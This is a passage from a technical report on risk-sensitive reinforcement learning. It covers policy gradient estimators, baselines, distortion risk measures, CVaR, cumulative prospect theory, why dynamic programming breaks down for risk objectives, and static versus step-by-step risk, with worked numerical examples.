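# Policy gradient methods for risk-sensitive reinforcement learning: objectives, estimators and convergence to stationary points

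## Returns, policy gradients and why risk needs a different gradient

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. Policy gradient methods are a main family of reinforcement learning algorithms. They give the program a rule for choosing actions that depends on adjustable parameters, run it, and use the sampled experience to shift the parameters in a direction estimated to improve performance. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) lists recent uses ranging from video games and robotics to large language models.

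Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average total reward. An average weighs each outcome only by its probability, so a policy with an excellent average can still occasionally produce a catastrophe. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the example of planning the shortest path to an organ for surgery, where some short paths run too close to an artery. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a quantity that depends on the whole spread of outcomes. This might be the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR), a mean under reweighted probabilities (a distortion risk measure), or a score from cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which treats gains and losses differently.

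### Episodes, returns and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle those probabilities, however the process arrived there. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Its return, written $R$, is the sum of the rewards along the way, sometimes with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards:

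$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Language-model training fits this framework. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward as zero until the last token, when a reward function grades the finished answer.

A parameterised policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ is a list of numbers, often the weights of a neural network. Since both the policy and the environment involve chance, the return is a random variable, and changing $\theta$ changes its distribution. If five episodes under one policy return 3, −8, 5, 4 and 6, their mean is 2, which does not show that one episode returned −8.

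### The ordinary policy gradient

Write $\tau$ for everything that happens in an episode and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability. The expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, and $\theta$ enters only through the probabilities. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\psi\big], \qquad \psi = \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

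The vector $\psi$ is the score of the episode. The last equality holds because $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a product of policy probabilities and transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients vanish. We can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing the transition probabilities, by running $m$ episodes and averaging $R_i \psi_i$. This likelihood-ratio estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true gradient.

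The algorithm built on it is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The name is an acronym for the factors in the update: a learning rate, the reward minus an offset, and the score. The offset, now usually called a baseline, costs nothing in bias. For any constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,\psi] = b \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau) = b\,\nabla \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

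an argument that *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) also gives in a couple of lines. The baseline need not be constant. In the condition that Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) state in *OrderGrad*, it may depend on the prompt or on other samples, but not on the trajectory whose score it multiplies.

Subtracting a baseline from the return makes the gradient estimate less noisy. For example, in a one-step problem with two actions, a single parameter $\theta$ can set the probability of the first action to $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score is then $1-\sigma(\theta)$ for the first action and $-\sigma(\theta)$ for the second. Suppose the first action gives a reward of 101 and the second 99, and $\theta = 0$, so both are equally likely. Without a baseline, a single episode gives an estimate of +50.5 or −49.5. These average to the true gradient,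 0.5, but it takes many episodes to estimate it accurately. With a baseline of 100, both outcomes give exactly 0.5, though in real problems some noise remains.

A popular baseline is the mean return of the other episodes in the batch. For the episode above that returned 6, the other four average 1, so its score gets the weight 5. Many implementations instead subtract the mean of the whole batch, which is 2 here. This mean includes the episode's own return, so it violates the independence condition. Han and Hu show that this is harmless because it only scales the estimate by $(m-1)/m$ (the weight is 4 instead of 5), which a larger learning rate can offset.

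The mean objective allows another reduction in variance. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so the zero-mean argument, applied at each step, lets the score at time $t$ multiply only the rewards from $t$ onward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the algebra. This works because the return inside the expectation is a sum of separate rewards. A nonlinear function of the total return does not generally split that way, so risk objectives generally do not allow this simplification. Even with these refinements, the noise is considerable. Paczolay and colleagues call the variance of the standard estimator "infamously large".

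### Describing a distribution of returns

The distribution function $F(x)$ is the probability that the return is at most $x$. The survival function, $1 - F(x)$, is the probability that it exceeds $x$. The order statistics, written $R_{(1)} \le \dots \le R_{(5)}$, are the five returns sorted in increasing order: −8, 3, 4, 5, 6. Three of the five are at most 4, so the sample estimates of $F(4)$ and $1 - F(4)$ are 0.6 and 0.4. A plug-in estimator replaces the true $F$ in a formula with sample proportions like these.

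The $\alpha$-quantile, which finance calls value at risk (VaR), is the smallest $x$ with $F(x) \ge \alpha$. In the list, the 0.4-quantile is 3. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) instead uses $F(x) > \alpha$, which would give 4. The two definitions differ only where $F$ is flat at exactly the level $\alpha$. As Parmas and colleagues explain, the $j$-th smallest of $k$ returns, an order statistic, is roughly the $j/(k+1)$ quantile. The mean of the worst 40% of the list is the average of −8 and 3, or −2.5.

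The mean also equals the area under the survival function to the right of zero minus the area under $F$ to the left of zero. For the five returns, the right-hand area is $3(0.8) + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3.6$ and the left-hand area is $8(0.2) = 1.6$, so the mean is 2. A distortion risk measure first transforms the survival probabilities and then computes the same areas.

### Why each episode's weight depends on the others

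The expected return is linear in the distribution of returns. If a fair coin toss decides at the start of each episode which of two policies to run, the expected return of the mixture is the average of the two policies' expected returns. Variance is not linear in this distribution. A policy whose return is always 0 and one whose return is always 1 both have variance zero, but their coin-toss mixture has variance 1/4.

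Carrasco and Cholaquidis (2026), in *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients*, explain why nonlinear objectives need a different gradient for bandits, which are decision problems without changing states. The mean reward is a sum of contributions from each action, and the usual estimators rely on this. With a nonlinear objective, the effect of a small change in the policy depends on the full mixture of rewards.

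Variance shows the trouble in two lines of algebra. With $\mu$ for the mean return, $\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mu^2$, and so

$$\nabla \operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R^2 - 2\mu R)\,\psi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^2\,\psi\big],$$

where the second step adds the constant $\mu^2$, which is a baseline and changes nothing. An episode with return 6 gets weight 16 if the policy's mean return is 2, and weight 0 if the mean is 6. Nothing inside the episode reveals which. Using the episode's own return as the estimate of $\mu$ makes every weight zero, and averaging a million such terms still gives zero.

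For variance, we can run a second, independent episode with return $R'$ and use $(R-R')^2$, whose mean is the variance up to a constant factor that drops out. Most risk objectives are harder to handle. Their gradients have the form $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(R)\,\psi]$, where $\varphi$ depends on the entire return distribution $F$ under the current policy. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a formula for the CPT value, and for the ordinary mean it reduces to $\varphi(R) = R$. Plugging in an estimate of $F$ from the batch gives a biased gradient estimate when $F$ passes through a nonlinear function, because the average of the plugged-in values differs from the value at the true $F$, as Vijayan and Prashanth (2021) point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*. Larger batches shrink the bias, but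 a small batch can push the parameters in a direction that is wrong on average, whereas under the mean objective it only adds noise.

### The missing Bellman equation

For the mean there is a classic alternative to gradients. A Bellman equation expresses the best achievable value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') \Big).$$

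Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and yields an optimal policy when the transition probabilities $P$ are known. It works because the overall mean equals the mean of the conditional means. Hau and colleagues note that most risk measures of the total return lack this property.

Suppose the objective is the mean of the worst half of returns, and a coin toss sends each episode left or right. On the left, the policy chooses between a sure return of 1 and a gamble that returns −10 or 20 with equal probability. If the right branch always returns 100, the worst half of episodes is exactly the left branch, so the gamble is better, with a mean of 5 against 1. If the right branch always returns 0, the sure option is better, with a worst-half mean of 0 against −5 for the gamble. The best action on the left therefore depends on the returns of a branch that the episode never entered,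 and it can't be computed from an equation that includes only what happens after the left-hand state.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, consider undiscounted problems of fixed length and objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution. They prove that dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the mean, the exponential utilities $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]$, and objectives that rank policies in the same way as one of these. Any objective it can optimise must satisfy two conditions. The ranking of options in one state must not depend on what happens in other states, which the coin-toss example violates, and it must not depend on the reward already collected. Quantiles do not vary continuously with the return distribution, but dynamic programming cannot exactly optimise them either, because they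 fail the first condition. Keeping track of the whole return distribution at every state does not enlarge the set of objectives that dynamic programming can exactly optimise.

For small $\lambda$, the exponential objective is approximately the mean return plus $\lambda/2$ times its variance, so a negative $\lambda$ penalises variance. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) builds a learning method on this objective's recursion and treats the recursion's nonlinearity as the main difficulty.

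Other objectives need a larger state. One option is to add the reward accumulated so far, which Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call "stock" in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They show that this restores dynamic programming for many objectives, including CVaR, but it adds a continuous state variable even when the original problem is finite. A second option, popular for CVaR, is to add a running risk level between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues found a counterexample in which this recursion evaluates a fixed policy correctly but can select a suboptimal one, no matter how finely the risk levels are divided. A similar recursion does work for VaR. For CVaR, Godbout and Durand later found a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level.

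A likelihood-ratio gradient avoids all this because it uses only each episode's complete return and score, which is one good reason to search over policies directly. The search is still limited to the policy class, and a policy that depends only on the current state may be unable to express the best behaviour.

### Nonconvex objectives and stationary points

With a single parameter, the objective can be drawn as a curve whose height is the objective's value. The objective is concave if a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes above it. Maximising a concave objective counts as a convex problem, and a method that keeps moving uphill approaches the highest value. A nonconvex objective can have several peaks, dips and level ledges, so a method that uses only the local slope will stop on a minor peak or a ledge as readily as on the highest peak.

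A first-order stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. It may be a maximum, a minimum or, with more than one parameter, a saddle point, where the function rises in one direction and falls in another. Because sampling never gives an exact zero, theorems are stated for points where the gradient's length is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Paczolay and colleagues write that a local optimum is the best one can hope for in full generality.

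Even the mean return is nonconvex in this sense. It is linear in the probabilities of episodes, but those probabilities are nonlinear functions of $\theta$. In the two-action example, the expected return is $99 + 2\sigma(\theta)$, which is S-shaped and flattens at both ends. At $\theta = -10$ the policy takes the worse action more than 99.99% of the time, but the gradient is below 0.0001, so the policy counts as approximately stationary with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Risk objectives add further curvature. For the CPT value, Lepel and Barakat attribute it to the utility functions and the probability weights.

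### Conventions

Papers in this area use different sign and scale conventions. In this report, a higher return is better, and CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. In papers that minimise costs, the bad tail is the upper one, and their level may correspond to $1-\alpha$. A distortion function $g$, with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$, acts on the survival probability, which is the probability of exceeding a given value. We use $\varepsilon$ as a bound on the norm of the gradient. Some papers instead bound the squared norm by $\varepsilon$, which bounds the norm by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and changes the exponent of $\varepsilon$ in the number of episodes required.

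## Choosing the risk objective and the policy class

Before computing any gradient, we must choose which function of the return distribution to maximise and what information the policy may use to pick an action. Both choices are easy to get wrong. A distortion function copied from an insurance paper can reward the gambles the user wanted to discourage, and some objectives are maximised only by a randomised policy.

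### Distortion risk measures

A distortion risk measure (DRM) applies $g$ to the survival probabilities and then computes the mean from the two areas on either side of zero:

$$\rho_g(R) = \int_0^\infty g\big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx \;-\; \int_{-\infty}^0 \Big(1-g\big(1-F(x)\big)\Big)\,dx.$$

Here $g$ is nondecreasing, with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$. When $g(s)=s$, the DRM is the mean. For $n$ returns, the DRM is a weighted average in which the $i$-th smallest return has weight $g\big(\tfrac{n-i+1}{n}\big)-g\big(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\big)$. The earlier returns −8, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean of 2. Under $g(s)=s^2$, their weights are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, and the DRM is −0.4. Under $g(s)=1-(1-s)^2$, the weights are reversed, and the DRM is 4.4.

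Almost every episode exceeds a very bad return, so such a return has a survival probability near 1. The slope of $g$ near $s=1$ therefore sets the weight of the worst returns, and the slope near $s=0$ sets the weight of the best ones. CVaR at level $\alpha$ spreads all the weight evenly over the worst share $\alpha$, so its distortion is flat up to $s=1-\alpha$ and then has slope $1/\alpha$:

$$g(s)=\max\{0,\;1-(1-s)/\alpha\}.$$

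VaR puts all the weight on a single quantile, so its distortion function $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 just above $s=1-\alpha$. Vijayan and Prashanth prefer smoother distortions to CVaR because CVaR gives equal weight to all outcomes below the threshold and none to those above it.

A one-step choice between a certain return of 2 and a gamble that returns 5 or 0 with equal probability shows how the objectives differ. The gamble's survival function equals 1/2 from 0 up to 5, so its DRM is $5\,g(1/2)$, while the certain return is worth 2 under every $g$. The gamble is therefore preferred exactly when $g(1/2) > 0.4$. It is worth 2.5 under the mean, 3.75 under $g(s)=1-(1-s)^2$, 1.25 under $g(s)=s^2$, and 0 under CVaR of the worst half. Raising the CVaR level $\alpha$ above 1/2 includes some of the 5s in the average, but the gamble is worth more than 2 only when $\alpha > 5/6$.

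### The sign trap

Insurance papers usually measure losses, so a larger number is worse. The small survival probabilities then belong to the largest losses, and a concave $g$ inflates them. *Dynamic Reinsurance in Discrete Time Minimizing the Insurer's Cost of Capital* (2020) states the standard result that a DRM is subadditive if and only if $g$ is concave. A risk measure is subadditive if the measured risk of two positions held together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Subadditivity is one of the four conditions for a "coherent" risk measure, and it is why concave distortions are considered cautious.

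For returns, the small survival probabilities belong to the best outcomes. A concave $g$ now overweights good luck, and a convex $g$ is the cautious choice. To translate an insurer's objective, set the loss to $-R$. The probability that the loss exceeds $y$ is one minus the probability that the return is at least $-y$, and substituting this into the integral gives

$$-\rho_g(-R)=\rho_{\hat g}(R),\qquad \hat g(s)=1-g(1-s).$$

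So minimising $\rho_g$ of the loss is the same as maximising $\rho_{\hat g}$ of the return, and converting $g$ to $\hat g$ turns a concave function into a convex one. *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) calls $\hat g$ the conjugate of $g$, and the reinsurance paper calls it the dual. As a check, the reinsurance paper's distortion for expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) is $\min\{u/(1-\beta),1\}$, where $\beta$ is a confidence level such as 0.95. Its dual is the CVaR distortion above with $\alpha=1-\beta$.

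Vijayan and Prashanth make this mistake: they recommend a concave $g$ because it makes the DRM coherent, and then maximise the DRM of the reward. All five smooth distortions they list are concave, so each gives the gamble a value above its mean of 2.5. The mistake changes the behaviour that the algorithm learns, but their theorems still hold, because the proofs need bounds on the derivatives of $g$ and work whether $g$ is concave or convex.

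Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, in *Policy Newton Methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, also maximise a distorted reward. On three standard test problems (cliff walk, cart pole and humanoid), their method found risk-seeking policies, as a concave distortion encourages. These policies also had a higher expected return than those of the risk-neutral version. No policy can have a higher expected return than the risk-neutral optimum, so the difference must be partly because the risk-neutral runs did not reach that optimum.

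Lepel and Barakat illustrate the correct signs with a simulation in which a house with solar panels and a battery trades electricity over 24 hours. They trained risk-averse, neutral and risk-seeking policies by weighting survival probabilities, using convex functions for risk aversion and concave ones for risk seeking. Over 10,000 test runs per policy, the risk-averse policy had the best left tail, the risk-seeking policy the best right tail, and the neutral policy the best mean. The risk-seeking policy sold aggressively when prices were high and sometimes had to buy power back at night.

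### Measures of spread

A distortion riskmetric drops two of the conditions on $g$. The function, now written $h$, still starts at $h(0)=0$, but it may fall as well as rise and need not end at 1, provided that its total movement up and down is finite. The definition becomes

$$\rho_h(R)=\int_0^\infty h\big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx+\int_{-\infty}^0\Big(h\big(1-F(x)\big)-h(1)\Big)\,dx.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every return adds $c\,h(1)$ to the objective's value. An objective that measures the level of returns therefore needs $h(1)=1$, the condition that *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics* (2023) calls cash additivity. A measure of pure spread has $h(1)=0$.

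Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, use the Gini deviation, which is half the expected absolute difference between two independent returns. Its distortion is $h(s)=s-s^2$. The gamble has a Gini deviation of 1.25 and the sure 2 has none. Luo and colleagues maximise the mean minus $\lambda$ times the Gini deviation, and combining the two terms gives the single distortion

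$$g(s)=(1-\lambda)s+\lambda s^2.$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is $s^2$, and the objective is the expected value of the lower of two independent draws of the return. The gamble is worth $2.5-1.25\lambda$, so the sure 2 scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. Values above 1 cause a different problem, because $g$ then slopes downwards near zero. With $\lambda=1.5$, the objective ranks a free lottery ticket below no ticket whenever the chance of winning is under one third.

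The main advantage of the Gini deviation over the variance is that maximising the mean minus a fixed multiple of the Gini deviation leads to the same choice in any units. If we multiply all rewards by $c > 0$, the mean and the Gini deviation both grow by the factor $c$, but the variance grows by $c^2$. Suppose instead that we maximise the mean minus 0.1 times the variance, and must choose between a sure 2 and a gamble that pays 5 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble scores 1.875, so we choose the sure 2. If we record the same payoffs in units ten times larger, the sure payoff becomes 0.2 and the gamble pays 0.5 or 0. The gamble then scores about 0.244, so we choose the gamble.

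### Cumulative prospect theory

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a model of how people choose between risky options, in 1992. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) brought it into reinforcement learning for systems whose outcomes people judge, such as travellers' delays at traffic lights. The CPT value has three components.

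The reference point $x_0$ separates gains from losses. In a medical example by Lepel and Barakat, a fall in pain from 7 to 5 feels different to a patient whose baseline is 3 than to one whose baseline is 5. The utilities $u^+$ and $u^-$ measure the sizes of gains and losses. A common choice is $u^+=(R-x_0)^a$ above the reference point and $u^-=\kappa(x_0-R)^a$ below it, each zero on the other side, with $a=0.88$ and $\kappa=2.25$. A $\kappa$ above 1 makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. The weight functions $w_+$ and $w_-$ distort probabilities, typically inflating small ones and shrinking large ones. Together,

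$$C(R)=\int_0^\infty w_+\big(P(u^+(R)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^\infty w_-\big(P(u^-(R)>z)\big)\,dz.$$

Every DRM is a CPT value with $x_0=0$, no distortion of the size of gains and losses, and weights $w_+(p)=g(p)$ and $w_-(p)=1-g(1-p)$. A DRM can combine extreme pessimism about rare losses with mild optimism about rare gains if $g$ is very steep near 1 and only slightly steep near 0. Lepel and Barakat's argument that the link between the two weights prevents this therefore seems too strong. The real limitation of a DRM is that it lacks a reference point, so adding a constant to every return shifts all DRM values equally and never changes a choice.

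People tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, a pattern called the reflection effect. For example, a person might prefer a sure 2 to an equal chance of 5 or 0, but prefer an equal chance of −5 or 0 to a sure −2. No DRM with a single $g$ can reproduce both choices, because it selects the sure 2 only if $g(1/2)$ is below 0.4 and selects the losing gamble, whose value is $-5(1-g(1/2))$, only if $g(1/2)$ is above 0.6.

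Lepel and Barakat trained three methods on these two problems: the ordinary policy gradient, one that maximised the exponential utility $2(1-e^{-R/2})$, and one that maximised a CPT value with $x_0=0$, $a=0.6$, $\kappa=2.5$ and weights that they describe as shrinking the probability 1/2. They used 1,000 episodes, a batch size of 10 and five random seeds, with the same settings for both problems.

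| Method | Sure 2 or gamble on 5 | Sure −2 or gamble on −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Gamble | Sure −2 |
| Exponential utility | Sure 2 | Sure −2 |
| CPT value | Sure 2 | Gamble |

Only the CPT method reproduced the reflection effect, but the experiment does not show that probability weights are responsible, because the curved utility alone explains both choices. With undistorted probabilities and $a=0.6$, the sure gain of 2 has utility $2^{0.6}\approx1.52$ and the gamble has $\tfrac12\cdot5^{0.6}\approx1.31$. For losses, both values are multiplied by $-2.5$, which reverses their order. At the more common $a=0.88$, the curved utility alone would not explain the choice on gains, since the gamble would be worth 2.06 and the sure gain 1.84. The method would then choose the sure gain only if $w_+(1/2)$ were below about 0.45.

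### Slopes, kinks and jumps

The table lists common distortions and their mirror images $1-g(1-s)$. In the first four rows $g$ is concave, as in Vijayan and Prashanth's list, and cautious maximisation of returns uses the mirror image. The CVaR and VaR rows already follow the convention for returns. The last two rows are probability weights from prospect theory, applied here as an ordinary $g$ to make the values comparable. The sure alternative is always worth 2.

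| Distortion | $g(s)$ | Mirror image | Value of gamble: $g$; mirror | Slope and curvature of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-power, $r\ge2$ | $1-(1-s)^r$ | $s^r$ | 3.75; 1.25 ($r=2$) | Bounded; slope at most $r$ |
| Quadratic, $0\le r\le1$ | $(1+r)s-rs^2$ | $(1-r)s+rs^2$ | 3.75; 1.25 ($r=1$) | Bounded; slope from $1+r$ down to $1-r$ |
| Exponential, $r>0$ | $\frac{1-e^{-rs}}{1-e^{-r}}$ | $\frac{e^{rs}-1}{e^r-1}$ | 3.11; 1.89 ($r=1$) | Bounded; slope at most $\frac{r}{1-e^{-r}}$ |
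| Logarithmic, $r>0$ | $\frac{\ln(1+rs)}{\ln(1+r)}$ | $1-\frac{\ln(1+r(1-s))}{\ln(1+r)}$ | 2.92; 2.08 ($r=1$) | Bounded; slope at most $\frac{r}{\ln(1+r)}$ |
| CVaR, worst share $\alpha$ | $\max\{0,1-\frac{1-s}{\alpha}\}$ | $\min\{\frac{s}{\alpha},1\}$ (mean of best share $\alpha$) | 0; 5 ($\alpha=\frac12$) | Kink at $1-\alpha$, where the slope goes from 0 to $1/\alpha$ |
| VaR, level $\alpha$ | 1 if $s>1-\alpha$, else 0 | 1 if $s\ge\alpha$, else 0 | 0; 5 ($\alpha=\frac12$) | Jump at $1-\alpha$ |
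| Tversky–Kahneman, $0<\eta<1$ | $\frac{s^\eta}{(s^\eta+(1-s)^\eta)^{1/\eta}}$ | – | 1.77 ($\eta=\frac12$) | Slope infinite at 0 and 1 |
| Prelec, $0<\eta<1$ | $\exp(-(-\ln s)^\eta)$ | – | 2.17 ($\eta=\frac12$) | Slope infinite at 0 and 1 |

A convex distortion does not guarantee a cautious choice. The mirrored logarithmic distortion with $r=1$ gives the gamble a value of 2.08, just above the sure option's 2. The two prospect-theory weights lead to opposite choices at the same $\eta$, so the choice depends on the functional form as well as the parameter.

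The last column matters because the gradient contains the slope of $g$, and the convergence proofs also depend on its curvature. Vijayan and Prashanth assume that the slope and curvature are both bounded, which is true for the first four rows but not the other four. CVaR has to be treated separately because its $g$ has a kink.

Weights with infinite slope cause problems for the CPT value itself, as well as for its gradient. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of a gain that exceeds $z$ with probability $1/z^2$ for $z\ge1$. Its mean is 2, but its CPT value is infinite under the weight $w(p)=p^{1/3}$. Bounded returns rule this out, but with steep weights the CPT value can still take many episodes to estimate. If $w$ behaves like $\sqrt p$ near zero, their bound on the number of episodes needed to estimate the CPT value to within $\delta$ grows as $\delta^{-4}$, compared with $\delta^{-2}$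 for weights of bounded slope.

Lepel and Barakat's remedy is to cut off a small piece of length $\nu$ at each end of the weight function and stretch the rest to fill the interval:

$$w_\nu(p)=\frac{w(\nu+(1-2\nu)p)-w(\nu)}{w(1-\nu)-w(\nu)}.$$

The new function still runs from 0 to 1 but has bounded slope and curvature. Using it changes the objective, most of all for the rare events that motivate the use of prospect theory. A smaller $\nu$ keeps the function closer to the original but leaves it steeper at the ends.

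### When the best policy is random or needs a memory

In a finite problem of fixed length, some policy that maximizes the mean return is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the time. Under CPT, an optimal policy may need to randomize and may also need to depend on the earlier history.

Lepel and Barakat prove the need for randomness with a one-step problem. Action A returns 1 for certain, and action B returns 1.5 or 0 with equal chance. Utility is linear, and $w_+$ has slope 5 up to $p=0.1$ and slope 5/9 afterwards, so the best tenth of outcomes carries half the weight. If the policy selects B with probability $q$, its value is

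$$w_+(1-q/2)+\tfrac12\,w_+(q/2).$$

Always choosing A gives 1, always choosing B gives about 1.08, and choosing B one time in five gives about 1.19. Mixing gives the highest value of the three because the 1.5 then occurs in exactly a tenth of episodes, the frequency at which the weight function boosts it most, and most of the other episodes return the certain 1 from A.

They leave open whether any weights besides the identity guarantee a deterministic optimum. In a finite problem, every convex $g$ does, including those for CVaR and $s^2$. Randomising at each step is equivalent to drawing one complete deterministic plan before the episode begins, so the survival function of the random policy is the average of the plans' survival functions. Because $g$ is convex, the DRM of the random policy is at most the average of the plans' DRMs, and the best single plan does at least as well.

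In the sure-2 example under $s^2$, a policy that gambles with probability $q$ is worth $2-2q+1.25q^2$. The value falls from 2 at $q=0$ to a low of 1.2 at $q=0.8$, then rises to 1.25 at $q=1$. Randomising never helps, and a gradient method that starts above $q=0.8$ climbs towards the gamble and away from the better action.

A two-step problem shows why the policy needs memory. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the policy does. The policy then chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble on 2 or 0. Lepel and Barakat use the same $w_+$ and the utility $1-e^{-R/2}$. With undistorted probabilities, this exponential utility would allow an optimal policy that ignores past rewards, but with $w_+$ no such policy is optimal. The best policy that ignores the first reward gambles 40% of the time and reaches a CPT value of about 0.616. A policy that never gambles after a 0 and gambles 40%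 of the time after a 1 reaches about 0.625. The gamble helps only when winning would bring the total to 3, the rare top outcome whose probability $w_+$ inflates.

Lepel and Barakat prove that a policy needs only the current state, the time and the reward accumulated so far when the objective depends only on the distribution of the total reward. Any policy that uses the full history can be replaced by one that, for each time $t$, state $s$ and accumulated reward $z$, selects each action as often as the original policy does when it reaches that combination. For example, if two equally likely histories lead to the same $(s,z)$ at the same time, and the original policy always selects A after one and B after the other, the new policy selects each half the time.

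Both policies start with the same state distribution and zero accumulated reward. If they have the same joint distribution of $(s,z)$ at time $t$, they also have the same joint distribution of $(s,z)$ and the action. The next state depends only on $s$ and the action, and the new total is $z$ plus the reward for that state and action. The distributions therefore agree at time $t+1$, and so on until the end of the episode. The proof assumes that the state and action determine the reward, but we can represent random rewards by adding intermediate states.

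The policy network should take the accumulated reward and the time as inputs, but many implementations leave them out. Lepel and Barakat mostly gave their own networks the current state and at most one earlier state, and found this adequate for their simple simulations.

### Risk of the total or risk at every step

All the objectives so far apply a risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. This is called static risk. The alternative applies it at every step, working backwards, to the immediate reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows:

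$$V_t(s)=\rho\big(r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big).$$

The two definitions can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the choice between the sure 2 and the gamble comes up 20 times in a row, without discounting, and $\rho$ is CVaR of the worst half. Always taking the sure 2 gives 40 under both definitions. Always gambling gives a total whose worst half averages about 41.2, because wins and losses largely cancel out over 20 rounds, so static CVaR ranks gambling higher. The step-by-step version values each gamble at 0, and therefore all 20 at 0, so it ranks the sure 2 higher. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*, note that the two definitions generally agree only for the mean and for the worst case.

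Papers use "dynamic" risk in different senses, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Huang and colleagues use "dynamic" for the risk of the whole return and "Markov coherent risk" for the step-by-step version. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning papers typically use "dynamic" for the step-by-step (or nested) version.

Step-by-step risk is attractive because it is time consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines this to mean that if two plans have the same cost now and the first is no riskier than the second from the next step onwards, then the first is no riskier today. Under mild conditions, only measures built recursively from one-step measures have this property. They also satisfy a Bellman equation, though *Ergodic Risk Measures* notes that the resulting number is hard to interpret.

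Static CVaR lacks the property. In the earlier coin-toss problem with 100 on the right branch, CVaR of the worst half initially favours taking the left-hand gamble on −10 or 20. If we reapply the same criterion after the coin has landed left, the gamble is worth −10, so the sure 1 is preferred. A user who cares about the total over many episodes should stick to the original plan, but one who must justify each decision when it arises has a reason to prefer measuring risk step by step.

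However, whether a policy is time-consistent depends on how risk is measured at each step. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) notes that a static risk measure can have several sets of dynamic equations, and that the choice of set determines the later problems for which a policy counts as optimal. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs, for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, a step-by-step risk measure under which that policy is time-consistent.

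A cruder approach penalises the variance of the individual rewards instead of the variance of their total. Luo and colleagues show how this can fail in a maze where each step gives a reward of $-1$ and reaching the goal gives a fixed bonus. On the safe path every reward is certain, so the total has zero variance. But the individual rewards differ, and their variance is 10 when the bonus is 10 and about 36 when it is 20. One method of this kind replaces each reward $r$ by $r-\lambda r^2+2\lambda r y$, where $y$ is the current average reward. With a bonus of 20 and $\lambda=0.1$, the reward for reaching the goal becomes $-20+4y$, which is positive only if $y$ exceeds 5. In their experiments, this change kept the agent from reaching the goal.

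## Deriving the gradient of a distribution-based objective

A policy's parameters $\theta$ affect a distortion risk measure (DRM) only through the distribution function $F$ of the return, so we can find the gradient by working out how $F$ changes with $\theta$ and then how the DRM changes with $F$. Vijayan and Prashanth did this for smooth distortions. The resulting gradient has the form $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(R)\,\psi]$ introduced earlier, with an explicit formula for $\varphi$.

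### The gradient as an integral over thresholds

Suppose every return lies between $-M$ and $M$, so that

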